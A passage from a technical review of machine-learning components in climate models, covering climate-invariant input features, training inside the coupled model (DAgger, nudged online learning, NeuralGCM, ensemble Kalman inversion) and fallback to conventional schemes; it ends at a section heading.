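Setting negative amounts to zero can turn random errors into a systematic one. Suppose a cell should stay free of cloud, and the network adds a random error at each step, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Without a correction, the average amount of cloud remains zero, although some values are negative and therefore impossible. If the software resets every negative amount to zero, the positive errors remain, and the average after n steps is roughly

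0.8·σ·√n

After 10,000 steps, the false cloud is about 80σ, even though the network's own predictions have no bias. In a real model, evaporation and other processes would remove some of it.

To test whether this effect mattered in their model, Hu and colleagues trained a second network to recognize cells where cloud should not change or should disappear completely. It was more than 94% accurate for every class, but using it made little difference to the average climate. They concluded that errors in the remaining cloudy cells were much larger.

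A correction can also keep a faulty run going. Hu and colleagues' model reset negative water amounts to zero, and the U-Nets without the two cloud rules completed the year despite their large temperature errors. Hu and colleagues did not report what would have happened without the reset, so it may not be why those runs finished. A developer who checked only for crashes would have accepted all of these networks.

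Developers can look for hidden faults by recording how often each constraint acts, how large the corrections are, and whether they mostly push in one direction. The figure of under 0.1% for the ICON runs covers only how often the constraints act. A correction that is rare but always adds water could still change the climate over ten years.

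## Climate-invariant features

A network with closed budgets can still fail in a warmer climate, because constraining its outputs doesn't change its inputs. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, so a network trained in a cool climate will receive humidity values in a warmer one that were absent from its training data. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) proposed rewriting inputs and outputs as variables whose distributions barely change between climates, then training the network on those variables. *Science Advances* published the work in 2024.

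Fixed formulas first transform the state of a column, and the network learns to map the transformed state to the tendencies. If that mapping is the same in every climate, data from one climate are enough to learn it. Exact invariance is hard to find, so Beucler and colleagues call a mapping climate-invariant if it stays roughly constant across climates.

### Relative humidity

Specific humidity, q, is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Vapour normally condenses when q exceeds its saturation value, q_sat. Near the surface, q_sat rises by about 7% per kelvin, so 8 K of warming multiplies it by 1.07⁸ ≈ 1.7. If the moistest air in a cold simulation holds 20 grams of vapour per kilogram, the moistest air in a simulation 8 K warmer holds about 34. A network trained on the cold simulation has no training data between 20 and 34 grams per kilogram.

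Relative humidity removes most of this change by dividing by the saturation value:

RH = q/q_sat ≈ (R_v/R_d)·p·q/e_sat(T)

Here p is pressure, e_sat(T) is the saturation vapour pressure at temperature T, and R_v and R_d are the gas constants of water vapour and dry air. Air that holds 16 of a possible 20 grams of water vapour has a relative humidity of 0.8, and so does air that holds 27.2 of a possible 34. Relative humidity stays between 0 and 1 in every climate, except in a few supersaturated columns.

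Beucler and colleagues also tried the saturation deficit, q_sat − q, the amount of vapour the air could still take up. At a relative humidity of 0.8, the deficit is 4 grams in the cold example and 6.8 grams in the warm one, so it shifts with the climate just as q does.

### Plume buoyancy and evaporation

For temperature, Beucler and colleagues calculate how buoyant a parcel of near-surface air would be if it rose to each level without mixing with its surroundings. Subtracting the near-surface temperature would cancel a uniform warming, but temperatures near the top of the troposphere hardly change as the surface warms, so the subtraction would create a new shift there.

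The calculation uses moist static energy, which adds up the energy that a kilogram of air has because of its vapour, its warmth and its height z:

h = L_v·q + c_p·T + g·z

L_v is the latent heat of vaporization, c_p the heat capacity of air and g the acceleration due to gravity. A rising parcel keeps the same h even as its vapour condenses, so its value near the surface, h_par, applies at every level. Its buoyancy is then

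B = g·(h_par − h_sat)/(κ·c_p·T), with κ = 1 + L_v²·q_sat/(R_v·c_p·T²)

where h_sat is the moist static energy that the surrounding air would have if it were saturated. The factor κ accounts for the part of the parcel's extra energy that takes the form of vapour instead of warmth. At 250 K with κ = 1.2, for example, an extra 3,000 joules per kilogram makes the parcel about 2.5 K warmer than its surroundings and accelerates it upward at about 0.1 m/s². When the climate warms, the parcel and its surroundings both warm, so the difference between them changes less than either temperature.

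The last transformation applies to the latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries from the surface into the air. This flux depends on the wind and on how far the air near the surface is from saturation. Dividing by the saturation deficit leaves a quantity that depends mainly on wind speed and air density:

transformed flux = LHF/[L_v·max(0.0001, q_sat − q)]

The humidities are taken at the lowest model level, and the 0.0001 prevents division by zero. The formula works less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow saturation humidity as closely.

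### Measuring how far the distributions move

Beucler and colleagues measured each variable's shift with the Hellinger distance. They rescaled the variable to run from 0 to 1 across all the climates, then compared its probability densities a(x) and b(x) in two of them:

H = √[½·∫(√a(x) − √b(x))² dx]

The distance is 0% if the two densities are identical and 100% if they don't overlap. The table gives distances between climates 8 K apart in two of the models used in the tests, one simulating an ocean-covered planet and the other a planet with continents.

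| Input | Ocean planet, raw | Ocean planet, transformed | Continents, raw | Continents, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity at 600 millibars | 35.1% | 8.2% | 29.5% | 5.3% |
| Temperature at 850 millibars | 64.3% | 14.7% | 37.3% | 7.6% |
| Temperature at 150 millibars | 33.5% | 42.2% | 34.4% | 20.9% |
| Latent heat flux | 14.5% | 9.9% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

Two of the eight distances increased. On the ocean planet, buoyancy at 150 millibars shifts more than temperature, and in the world with continents, the transformed latent heat flux shifts slightly more than the raw one. Beucler and colleagues kept both transformations because they improved predictions in warmer climates. They also rejected a simpler scaling of the latent heat flux that gave a smaller distance on the ocean planet but worse predictions. The distance is therefore useful for screening formulas but can't replace testing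 the trained network.

### Training in the cold and testing in the warm

The tests used three atmospheric models. Two are superparameterized, one for an ocean-covered planet and one for an Earth-like world with continents and seasons. Each of these two was run in a reference climate and with the surface 4 K colder and 4 K warmer. The third, a storm-resolving model of an ocean-covered planet, was run in only two climates, 4 K apart, and its output was averaged onto a 96 km grid. Beucler and colleagues ranked the candidate formulas on the change from the cold to the reference climate in one model, so that the warmest simulations could serve as an independent check.

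The table shows squared errors in W²/m⁴ for networks in the two superparameterized models. "Changed temperature" means the same world with a surface 8 K warmer or colder, and "changed geography" means the other world at the same temperature setting.

| Training world | Inputs | Same world | Changed temperature | Changed geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet | Raw | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
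| Cold ocean planet | Transformed | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Warm ocean planet | Raw | 362 | 386 | 1,354 |
| Warm ocean planet | Transformed | 355 | 199 | 1,241 |
| Cold Earth-like world | Raw | 116 | 709 | 247 |
| Cold Earth-like world | Transformed | 114 | 292 | 312 |

An offline test in the training climate could not have revealed the difference, because raw and transformed inputs gave almost the same error there. When the ocean planet warmed by 8 K, the raw network's error rose to nearly 13 times its original value, almost three times that of a linear regression. This error also grew as the network trained longer in the cold climate. The transformed network's error was 422, only 17% above the 362 of a raw network trained in the warm climate.

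Relative humidity accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the error by a factor of five to ten in the warm tropics, where the raw network failed worst. Buoyancy and the rescaled latent heat flux brought smaller gains. The order also matters, because transforming temperature appeared harmful when Beucler and colleagues did it without first transforming humidity.

The evidence that the transformations help with changes in geography is weaker. When moved from the cold ocean planet to the Earth-like world, the transformed network did much better than the raw one but still worse than linear regression, which had an error of 242. In the opposite direction, the transformations increased the error. Adding dropout and batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network during training, lowered the transformed network's error to 224 in the first case and 229 in the second. But these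 standard techniques did not solve the warming problem, since with raw inputs they raised the error in the warm climate from 2,167 to 3,225.

Transforming the outputs helped little. Beucler and colleagues tried quantile mapping, which replaces a prediction at a given percentile of the cold climate's heating rates with the value at the same percentile of the warm climate's. This raised R² for heating at 500 millibars only from 0.58 to 0.62, and it requires knowing the warm distribution in advance. Training the network to predict percentiles directly gave poor results in both climates.

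### Coupled runs in present and warmer climates

All of these tests were offline. In the coupled runs of *Navigating the Noise*, Lin and colleagues found that reverting from relative to specific humidity cut the survival rate by 26 percentage points but did not detectably change the temperature error of the surviving runs.

Running a coupled network in an unfamiliar climate is a harder test. In *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) trained 330 networks for each of four designs on an ocean-covered planet, then ran them for a year with the sea surface 4 K warmer. Only 4.5% of the networks that used specific humidity as an input completed the year, compared with 13% of those that used relative humidity. Adding wind, ozone and the sun's angle to relative humidity raised the completion rate to 23%, although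 it also increased offline error in the warm climate. Lin and colleagues conclude that such design choices help but don't remove the need to train on several climates.

*Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (Germain, Balogh and colleagues, 2025) reports no stability problems. The network replaced only the heating and moistening from deep convection in the French model ARP-GEM, and conventional schemes handled the other processes. With the sea surface 4 K warmer, five-year runs finished using either humidity variable.

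Accuracy did depend on the choice of humidity variable. With total specific humidity, the root-mean-square error of the rainfall map was 0.65 mm per day in the present climate and 0.98 in the warmer one. Relative humidity lowered the warm-climate error to 0.85. It also reduced the error in outgoing infrared radiation from 4.98 to 3.72 W/m², but worsened the pattern of reflected sunlight, perhaps because the runs had too much liquid cloud. These results come from one network per design, so some of the differences could be due to the random seed.

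Germain and colleagues also found that a network transferred better from the warmer climate to the present one than in the other direction. O'Gorman and Dwyer had already explained this pattern. A warm climate still contains cool columns outside the tropics, which resemble tropical columns in a colder climate, but a cold climate has nothing like the warmest tropical air in a warm one. Developers who can simulate only one climate in detail may therefore do better to choose a warm one.

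Relative humidity has since become common in coupled work. All 90 networks in the contest follow-up by Lin and colleagues used it, but they kept temperature and latent heat flux raw and were tested only in the present climate. The two warm-climate studies also left those inputs raw, so their results are evidence about relative humidity, not the full set of transformations.

Models can also respond plausibly to warming without these transformations. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested NeuralGCM, which combines a physical solver with neural networks and does not rely on the transformations. They ran 36-year simulations with the sea surface 2 K and 4 K warmer. The changes in global temperature and rainfall resembled those in conventional models, but the warming of the upper atmosphere and the response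 of the stratosphere differed. To improve stability, they held the global average surface pressure fixed.

### Matching distributions with a different mapping

Matching the distribution of each variable separately doesn't ensure that the network receives familiar combinations of values. Suppose relative humidity at each of two levels is 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half. In the cold climate the two levels always have the same humidity, while in the warm climate they always differ. The distribution at each level is unchanged, but every column in the warm climate is new to a network trained on the cold one.

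The correct output can also change while the inputs stay the same. In the earlier humidity example, air at a relative humidity of 0.8 holds 16 grams of vapour in the cold climate and 27.2 in the warm one. If a storm turns a quarter of that vapour into rain, it produces 4 grams in the cold climate and 6.8 in the warm one. A network that received only relative humidity would predict the same amount of rain in both climates.

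Buoyancy and the other inputs supply some of the missing information, but perhaps not enough. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) tested a network with relative humidity and buoyancy as inputs in a climate 4 K warmer. The network predicted too little rain throughout the tropics, while one with raw inputs predicted too much. Liu and O'Gorman warn that hand-made transformations meant to make inputs invariant can discard useful information. That would fit the rainfall deficit, though they did not test this explanation.

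### When the loop causes the shift

Beucler and colleagues designed the transformations for external shift, but the survival results in an unchanged climate suggest they can also help with self-induced shift. Lin and colleagues said they tested relative humidity because of this possibility.

The benefit of climate-invariant features should depend on the kind of error. Suppose a coupled run drifts until every level is 3 K too warm, with normal relative humidity. Specific humidity is then about 22% too high, which could put raw inputs outside the training range. Relative humidity and buoyancy would stay nearly normal, so a network using them would not have to extrapolate. If the network's errors instead produce supersaturated air or an impossible vertical pattern, the transformed inputs will also be unlike the training data.

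Hiding a drift from the network can also prevent it from correcting the drift. A real atmosphere loses more heat by radiation as it warms, which counteracts the warming. A network whose inputs barely change with a uniform warming can't respond to it properly, much as the network in the two-mode example failed to damp mode 2. The risk is greatest when the network also supplies the radiative heating, as the networks of Beucler and colleagues did. The coupled tests don't show how serious the risk is, because the networks in those tests still received the temperature itself.

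Relative humidity might also help coupled runs survive by changing the network's slopes. Beucler and colleagues estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions and found that the transformed network relied more on conditions near the level it was predicting. In the raw network, moisture high in the column appeared to influence moistening far below, much like the reversed causation in Brenowitz and Bretherton's work. However, the slopes, which matter for stability, still linked distant levels after the transformation. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording how often coupled runs with each humidity variable leave the training range, and comparing the slopes while the runs are still inside it.

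### Features without a physical law

The three formulas depend on well-understood physics. Where no such formula exists, a network can learn the features itself. The method of Liu and O'Gorman uses an encoder, a network that compresses each column into a few features per level. A decoder reconstructs the column from the features, and a predictor uses them to estimate the tendencies. Training minimizes

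(1 − λ₁ − λ₂)·(reconstruction error) + λ₁·(prediction error) + λ₂·(distance between climates)

To calculate the distance for one feature, the software sorts its values in each climate and averages the gaps between values of equal rank. The method needs inputs from the warm climate but not the correct outputs, which are much harder to obtain.

In an offline test at 4 K of warming, the average R² was 0.26 with raw inputs, 0.46 with hand-made features (relative humidity and buoyancy), and 0.53 with learned features. The hand-made features gave more consistent results across five seeds. When the networks also had to predict radiative heating, the two kinds of feature performed about equally well in the warm climate. Liu and O'Gorman have not yet tested the learned features in coupled runs.

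Learned features also show why a matching distribution can't define invariance. An encoder that returned the same number for every column would produce identical distributions in the two climates, but its output would contain no information. To avoid this, Liu and O'Gorman chose the largest λ₂ that still left the features with enough variation. Their distance measure compares one feature at one level at a time, so combinations of features can still shift between climates.

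A better criterion is that the same feature values should require the same output in every regime. Checking this takes correct outputs from at least two regimes, and the seasons may provide them without new simulations. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained about 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall from temperature, air moisture and the height of a pressure surface. They trained each design on the cool season and tested it on the warm one, then trained it again on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs with smaller errors across seasons also tended to have smaller errors across decades.

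A seasonal test might have given early warning that the ICON cloud scheme, which was trained on winter data, would match July observations poorly. But a seasonal test covers only states that occur in the real atmosphere, so it can't test for self-induced shift.

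## Training the component inside the loop

Stored data contain few of the states that a component's own errors produce, and constraining outputs or transforming inputs doesn't add them. Developers can add these states by running the component in its loop during training. They then need correct answers for the new states, which can come from a trusted model, recorded weather or the long-run statistics of the real system.

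### Dataset aggregation

Ross and colleagues designed dataset aggregation, or DAgger, to avoid the εT² growth in errors that behaviour cloning risks. Applied to a learned parameterization, it works as follows:

1. Train a network on the reference data.
2. Run it in the host model and record the states it visits.
3. Use the trusted source, such as a cloud-resolving model, to compute the correct output for each recorded state.
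4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and retrain on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the network that scores best in validation.

In the early rounds, the trusted source can take over some of the steps, for example half in the second round and a quarter in the third. This keeps a poor first network from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never visit.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. The learner steered from the screen image, and a human supplied the correct steering. With ordinary cloning, more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With aggregation, which added about 1,000 examples per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second game, the cloned player often got stuck against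 obstacles. The expert it copied always jumped from a distance, so the data didn't show what to do right next to an obstacle until aggregation added those situations.

The theory guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most about uεT. Here ε is the lowest average error any single policy could reach on all the states collected, and u is again the most one mistake can add to the total cost. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training objective, which neural networks don't have, so the guarantee is only a guide for them.

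*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes Data as Demonstrator, which extends dataset aggregation to multi-step prediction, where each step's error carries into the next. Aggregation has improved a component in one regime while harming it in another. Its main practical limit is that it needs a trusted source to supply correct outputs for the states the component reaches. Recorded weather can't serve as that source, because nobody can set the real atmosphere to a state that a faulty network produced and watch what happens next.

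### Running a detailed model alongside

*Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* proposes getting the answers while the simulation runs. A coarse model with the network and a high-resolution model run in parallel. At every step, the software nudges the detailed model, meaning that it pulls the model part of the way toward the coarse one. The detailed model then shows roughly what the clouds would do in the states the network has created. The network's target is

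target = (change in the detailed model − part due to nudging) − (change from the coarse model's other physics)

Suppose a layer is at 290 K in the coarse model and 289 K in the detailed one, and nudging moves the detailed layer a tenth of the way toward the coarse one each step. If the detailed layer warms by 0.4 K in one step, 0.1 K comes from nudging and 0.3 K from the detailed model's own physics. If the coarse model's solver and remaining schemes warm its layer by 0.5 K, the network should supply −0.2 K to bring the total to 0.3 K.

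The nudging strength is a compromise. Strong nudging can push the detailed model into unrealistic behaviour or make it blow up, while weak nudging lets the two models drift apart until the targets become meaningless.

Rasp demonstrated the procedure on the Lorenz-96 model, a standard toy atmosphere. It has 36 slow variables arranged in a ring, each tied to ten fast ones:

dXₖ/dt = −Xₖ₋₁·(Xₖ₋₂ − Xₖ₊₁) − Xₖ + F − h·c·Ȳₖ

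X is a slow variable, Ȳ is the average of its fast variables, and F, h and c are constants. The parameterization had to predict the last term from Xₖ alone. Rasp first trained it on data with the wrong constants, then switched to coupled learning with the correct ones. The slope and intercept of a straight-line fit moved close to the correct values, and a network with 1,153 parameters gradually approached the correct curve.

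This shows that the algorithm can correct a badly trained component, but not that it can fix an instability, because in Lorenz-96 a parameterization trained offline is already stable and has no major bias. For that reason, Rasp calls the experiment mostly a sanity check.

A real test would be easiest in superparameterized models, because they already run a cloud model in every column. The cloud model would keep running, but the host model would use the network's output, and the difference between the two outputs would be the training error. The published version of this method resembles dataset aggregation but discards its examples after each update, so the network could forget what it learned from them.

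### Training through the host model

In both methods, the network still learns from its error one step ahead. Training through the host also uses the errors that the network's output causes in later steps. The software runs the coupled model for several steps, compares the result with the true weather, and works backwards through every step to find how each network parameter affected the error.

A small change in the parameters θ at step t changes the next state by Δt·∂f/∂θ. Every later step multiplies that change by its Jacobian, so the training objective depends on the network's slopes and on the host's response to them. In the two-mode example, a loss over one day would heavily penalize the network that ignored mode 2, because its error in that mode grows from 0.0015 after one step to about 0.97 after 48.

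The calculation needs a host whose code can compute the host's own slopes, D′. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) built such a host for NeuralGCM, described in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. A conventional solver computes the large-scale flow, and one neural network, applied to each column of the atmosphere, supplies the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and other unresolved processes. They trained NeuralGCM on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model.

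Early in training, the network can't predict several days ahead, so Kochkov and colleagues lengthened the forecasts gradually, which they call critical. For the models with 2.8° and 1.4° grids (roughly 300 and 150 km), they began with 12-hour forecasts and added 12 hours at a time, up to 72. At 2.8°, a 72-hour forecast contains 360 solver steps.

They also trained 2.8° models on shorter forecasts, which gives the most direct evidence that training in the loop matters.

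| Longest forecast in training | Behaviour of the 2.8° model |
|---|---|
| 1 hour (one call to the network) | Unstable after very few days |
| 12 hours | Much less stable; error rises sharply after 13 days |
| 72 hours | 22 of 37 runs completed 40 years |

The 12-hour model had the same architecture and settings as the 72-hour one, so the difference probably comes from the length of the forecasts. With only one network of each kind, though, the comparison can't rule out an effect of the random seed.

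The loss has three parts. The first is squared error, with fine detail filtered out at longer lead times because nobody can predict the exact position of small features several days ahead. A model trained to match them will predict a blurred average. The second part rewards a realistic amount of variation at each spatial scale, and the third penalizes average bias. Training on plain squared error improved forecast scores by several percent, but the simulated weather lost its realistic variation across scales over time. The lowest short-term error therefore does not necessarily give the best long simulation, even when the component is trained inside the loop.

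### How many runs stayed stable

NeuralGCM's weather forecasts were competitive with those of the best physical and machine-learning models of the time. To simulate climate, Kochkov and colleagues prescribed the observed sea surface temperature and sea ice and started 37 runs of the 1.4° model from different dates. Of these, 35 completed two years. Their average global temperature was within 0.16 K of the reference through 2020, compared with 0.45 K for using the 1990–2019 average. One run produced 83 tropical cyclones in a year, compared with 86 in the reference.

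The 40-year experiment used the 2.8° model. Of its 37 runs, 15 (41%) became unstable. If the risk of instability is the same every year, it is about 1.3% per year, and only about 27% of runs would complete a century. The 22 runs that stayed stable all had a smaller temperature bias at the 850-millibar level than any of the 22 conventional models in the comparison.

These figures come from selected models. The coarser versions needed little enough compute to train that the researchers could search a wide range of settings for stable ones, so another network trained the same way may do worse. The 37 runs also differ only in their starting date, so they don't measure variation between seeds.

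Networks trained offline can also be stable in the loop, and some ran for five years in the contest follow-up.

### Independent tests of NeuralGCM

Chen and colleagues tested a later 2.8° version, which includes random inputs and was trained on data from 2001 to 2018. They started it from 526 observed winter storms over the western North Pacific. It followed the storms' development well for two days, but by the third day it made them 50 to 63% too strong and too large. Errors were also larger for storms from before the training period. As a fraction of the observed variation, the error in the height of the 500-millibar surface over the first three days averaged 0.45 for 1979–2000 and 0.38 for 1979–2020.

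The model did better on El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The correlation between its map of rainfall changes and the observed map was 0.91, compared with an average of 0.84 for conventional models. But the model exaggerated the asymmetry between El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña.

The warming experiments show more serious errors. The table gives changes per kelvin of sea surface warming. The jets are the bands of strong westerly wind in each hemisphere.

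| Response | Conventional models, +4 K | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | 1.05 K | 0.97 K at +2 K; 0.75 K at +4 K |
| Global rainfall | +3.4% | +4.2% at +2 K; +4.1% at +4 K |
| Northern jet | 0.38° toward the pole | 0.20° toward the pole, not significant |
| Southern jet | 0.38° toward the pole | 0.64° toward the equator |

Global rainfall looks reasonable even though the southern jet moves in the wrong direction. The air temperature response also weakens as the ocean warms. The first 2 K of ocean warming heats the air by 1.94 K, but the next 2 K adds only about 1.06 K. In one-year runs at +4 K, the response was 0.89 K per kelvin, so part of the weakening may develop over time. That would fit the drift Kochkov and colleagues found in their own warm simulations, although the one-year runs also used a different pattern of sea temperatures.

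The largest errors are in the stratosphere and just below it. Eleven of the model's 37 levels lie above the 100-millibar surface, but the training loss stops at 30 millibars and directly constrains only four stratospheric levels. The network also receives no information about carbon dioxide or ozone, which largely control stratospheric temperature. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network learned from past weather that the stratosphere cools when the surface warms, and that it now reproduces this cooling without its cause.

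### Calibration without gradients

Most climate models can't supply derivatives. Ensemble Kalman inversion avoids the need for them by running the whole coupled model many times with different parameter values. It then estimates from those runs how the parameters affect chosen statistics, such as an average temperature or the period of an oscillation. In a common form, the update for each set of parameters θ is

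new θ = θ + C(θ,g)·[C(g,g) + Γ]⁻¹·(y − g)

In this update, g is the list of statistics from the run with θ, and y holds their true values. C(θ,g) is the covariance between parameters and statistics across the runs, C(g,g) is the covariance of the statistics, and Γ is the variance due to natural fluctuations. Suppose that, across the runs, one parameter has a standard deviation of 0.1, the period of an oscillation has a standard deviation of 2 months, and their correlation is 1. Their covariance is then 0.2, and the period's variance is 4. If Γ is 0.5 and a run's period is 4 months too short, the update raises the parameter by 0.2/(4 + 0.5) × 4 ≈ 0.18.

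Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander (2023), in *Explainable Offline-Online Training of Neural Networks for Parameterizations*, used the method to repair a network that failed when coupled to a one-dimensional model of the quasi-biennial oscillation. In this oscillation, winds high above the equator alternate between westerly and easterly over a cycle of about 28 months. Gravity waves drive it by transferring momentum to the wind as they rise and dissipate. The network, which has 12 layers and about 11,600 parameters, predicts this momentum transfer from the wind profile.

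The network trained on 100 simulated years had an offline error of 3% and kept the oscillation realistic for 1,000 years. When the network was trained on only 18 months, the error was 32% and the oscillation became unrealistic after the first few cycles. In this case, an offline test could have revealed the problem, especially a test of extremes. For the strongest 1% of pushes, the squared correlation with the truth was 0.14, compared with 0.99 for the network trained on 100 years.

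Pahlavan and colleagues then used wind statistics to adjust only the second and eleventh layers of the weaker network. They first tried to match the oscillation's period and amplitude. This produced false solutions, including one in which the wind pattern moved upward instead of downward. Adding covariances between the winds at different heights, for a total of 85 statistics, restored a realistic oscillation.

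The repaired network was still inaccurate for the rarest, strongest pushes, because the wind statistics barely constrain them. The researchers began from the network trained offline and warn that random starting values can make the method fail.

Keeping most of the physical equations also reduces the number of unknowns. In *Online Learning of Entrainment Closures in a Hybrid Machine Learning Parameterization*, Christopoulos, Lopez-Gomez and colleagues (2024) learned only the rates at which rising air mixes with its surroundings. They calibrated the scheme against profiles of quantities such as entropy, instead of tendencies, and it remained accurate for shallow clouds over warmer seas. The reference simulations took their large-scale conditions from a climate model, so this calibration did not include the response of the global winds. That response needs its own test, because Brenowitz and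 Bretherton's network was stable in single columns but crashed in three dimensions.

### Computing cost and chaos

Training through a host takes a lot of memory, because the backward calculation needs the intermediate states of the forward run. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025), which uses NeuralGCM to search for starting conditions that lead to extreme heat, reduces memory use with checkpointing, which stores only some of the states and recomputes the others when needed. The amount of computation also rises quickly as grids get finer. Training took one day on 16 of Google's AI processors for the 2.8° version of NeuralGCM, and three weeks on 256 for a 0.7° version.

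Ensemble Kalman inversion doesn't need derivatives, but it does need many model runs. The oscillation study used 200 runs of 15 years in each of ten rounds, or 30,000 simulated years. This is easy with a one-dimensional model. NeuralGCM at 2.8° simulates about 960 years per day on one processor core, so it would need about a month on that core to simulate as many years. Most global models would require far too much computation.

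Chaos limits training through the host even with unlimited computing power. If small differences double every two days, the derivative of the final state with respect to an early change grows about 2.8-fold in three days, but more than 30,000-fold in 30. The 30-day gradient is accurate only for tiny parameter changes and is of little use for improving the simulated climate. Long-run statistics usually respond more smoothly to parameter changes, which is the main advantage of calibrating against them.

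### Learning to cancel the host's errors

A component trained in the loop learns whatever brings the whole model closer to the truth, including corrections for errors in other parts of the model. In the nudging example, the coarse model's other physics warmed the layer by 0.5 K. Suppose the correct value was 0.4 K. The clouds' true effect is then −0.1 K, but the network learns −0.2 K, which cancels the extra 0.1 K of warming from the other physics.

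If developers later correct the solver, the network will cool the layer by an extra 0.1 K at every step. With 30-minute steps, that is 4.8 K per day until some other process counteracts it. Refining the grid, changing the time step or replacing another scheme could expose the same kind of error. An offline test against the true cloud effect would also reject this network, although it is the better one for the original host.

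Rasp expects this compensation whenever the detailed model is a separate three-dimensional simulation, because the network then has to make up for everything missing from the coarse model. Superparameterization largely avoids it, since the small cloud model calculates only the effect of the clouds.

Kochkov and colleagues say that NeuralGCM's network may also correct its solver's errors. They calculate rainfall minus evaporation from the water the network adds or removes, and at 1.4° resolution the resulting map has clear artifacts. These corrections could explain the artifacts, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

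The size of the problem is unknown. A direct test would keep the trained network fixed, change the solver's grid or time step, and measure how much worse the coupled run becomes. Chen and colleagues suggest a related check in which the network is switched off and the solver alone is compared with known solutions or with a finer version of itself. Until someone runs such tests, it is safest to treat a component trained in the loop as specific to its host, and to repeat the coupled tests whenever the host changes.

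### Three days of training and forty years of simulation

Kochkov and colleagues regard their results as strong evidence that learning to predict short-term weather is an effective way to tune a model for climate. The 22 completed runs support this for the present climate. Errors that ruin a simulation within weeks are usually visible within three days, but training on shorter forecasts missed them, and the resulting simulations failed.

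Slow errors are harder to detect. A false warming of 0.001 K per day adds 0.003 K in three days, far less than an ordinary forecast error. Over 40 years it would add almost 15 K if nothing opposed it. The prescribed sea surface temperature in the NeuralGCM runs opposes such warming, so these runs are a weak test of slow drift. Kochkov and colleagues expect that processes with only a subtle effect on daily weather, such as the response of clouds to warming, will need other training methods.

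A three-day loss can also miss fast failures if they begin in states that training never reaches. Every training forecast starts from real weather, so training covers at most three days of the network's own influence. In one 1.4° run, the temperature field still looked realistic on day 388, but on day 389 unrealistic temperature changes appeared in the south of the Indian Ocean, and by day 392 they had spread across it. This failure took only a few days, but it began after more than a year of self-induced shift.

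Longer forecasts would reach more of these states, but chaos makes their gradients useless. Dataset aggregation can use states from any point in a run, provided a detailed model can supply the answers. Calibration against long-run statistics covers the whole run, but only for quantities developers choose to measure. Combining methods is therefore more promising than using any one alone. Offline training would provide a good starting point, forecasts of a few days would correct fast errors, and long-run statistics would be used to adjust a small number of parameters. Pahlavan and colleagues have shown that offline training and calibration against long-run statistics work together, though only in one dimension.

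## Falling back on a trusted solver when the component is unsure

No training method covers every state a component can reach, so some developers add a fallback. While the simulation runs, a detector checks each input and sends unfamiliar cases to a trusted method, usually the conventional scheme or exact solver that the component replaces. The detector has to identify bad cases without access to the right answer. If the component is meant to save time, those cases also have to be rare.

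### A network that predicts its own error

Heuer (2025), in *Toward Physically Consistent, Accurate and Stable Machine Learning-Based Convection Parameterizations for ICON*, mixed a learned convection scheme with ICON's conventional one. The network was trained on ClimSim, which comes from a different climate model, so some of its inputs in ICON were bound to be unfamiliar. It outputs both the tendencies and an estimate of how large their error will be. Because the correct tendencies are available during training, the software can penalize the difference between the estimated and actual error.

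In a coupled run, both schemes calculate tendencies for every column, and the software combines them:

mixed tendency = λ·(network) + (1 − λ)·(conventional scheme)

The weight λ depends on q, the percentile at which the estimated error would fall among those in a validation set:

λ = 1 − (q − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀), limited to the range from 0 to 1

With p₀ = 10 and p₁ = 60, the model uses only the network below the 10th percentile and only the conventional scheme above the 60th. At the 45th percentile, the network's weight λ is 0.3. If the network predicts 4 K of heating per day and the conventional scheme predicts 2 K, the model applies 2.6 K per day.

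The table gives the root-mean-square error of average rainfall at each latitude, in millimetres per day.

| Scheme | One-year run | 20-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.491 | 0.382 |
| Network alone | 0.600 | 0.459 |
| Mixed, p₀ = 10 and p₁ = 60 | 0.387 | 0.380 |

The mixed scheme's clear lead over the conventional one almost disappeared in the longer run. Heuer had tested 181 candidate schemes in one-year runs and picked these thresholds because they gave the lowest rainfall error, so part of the early lead was probably luck. The mixed scheme still had the smallest error in average near-surface temperature over the 20 years. It was 0.26 K too cold, while the conventional scheme was 0.50 K too warm and the network alone was 1.03 K too warm.

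Training with noisy inputs, rather than mixing, made the 20-year runs stable. The original schemes became unstable after 1.5 to 3 years. Heuer then continued training with random noise added to the inputs, raising the noise gradually as long as R² fell by no more than 0.2. After this, the mixed scheme and the network alone both completed 20 years. Such noise makes a network respond more smoothly to small disturbances, much as averaging over altered inputs did for Brenowitz and colleagues.

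The network may also underestimate its own error. If these estimates had followed the same distribution in ICON as in the validation set, the network's average weight would have been 0.35, but it was 0.67. The estimated errors were smaller in ICON even though the inputs had shifted. ICON may have contained more columns that are easy to predict, but Heuer considers it possible that the network is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The error estimate is itself a network output, so it isn't guaranteed to be accurate outside the training data.

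This fallback improves accuracy, but both schemes run in every column, and coupling the network makes ICON take about twice as long. The conventional scheme is stable but has well-known errors, so it can be trusted only to a limited extent.

### From one grid point in a thousand to half the columns

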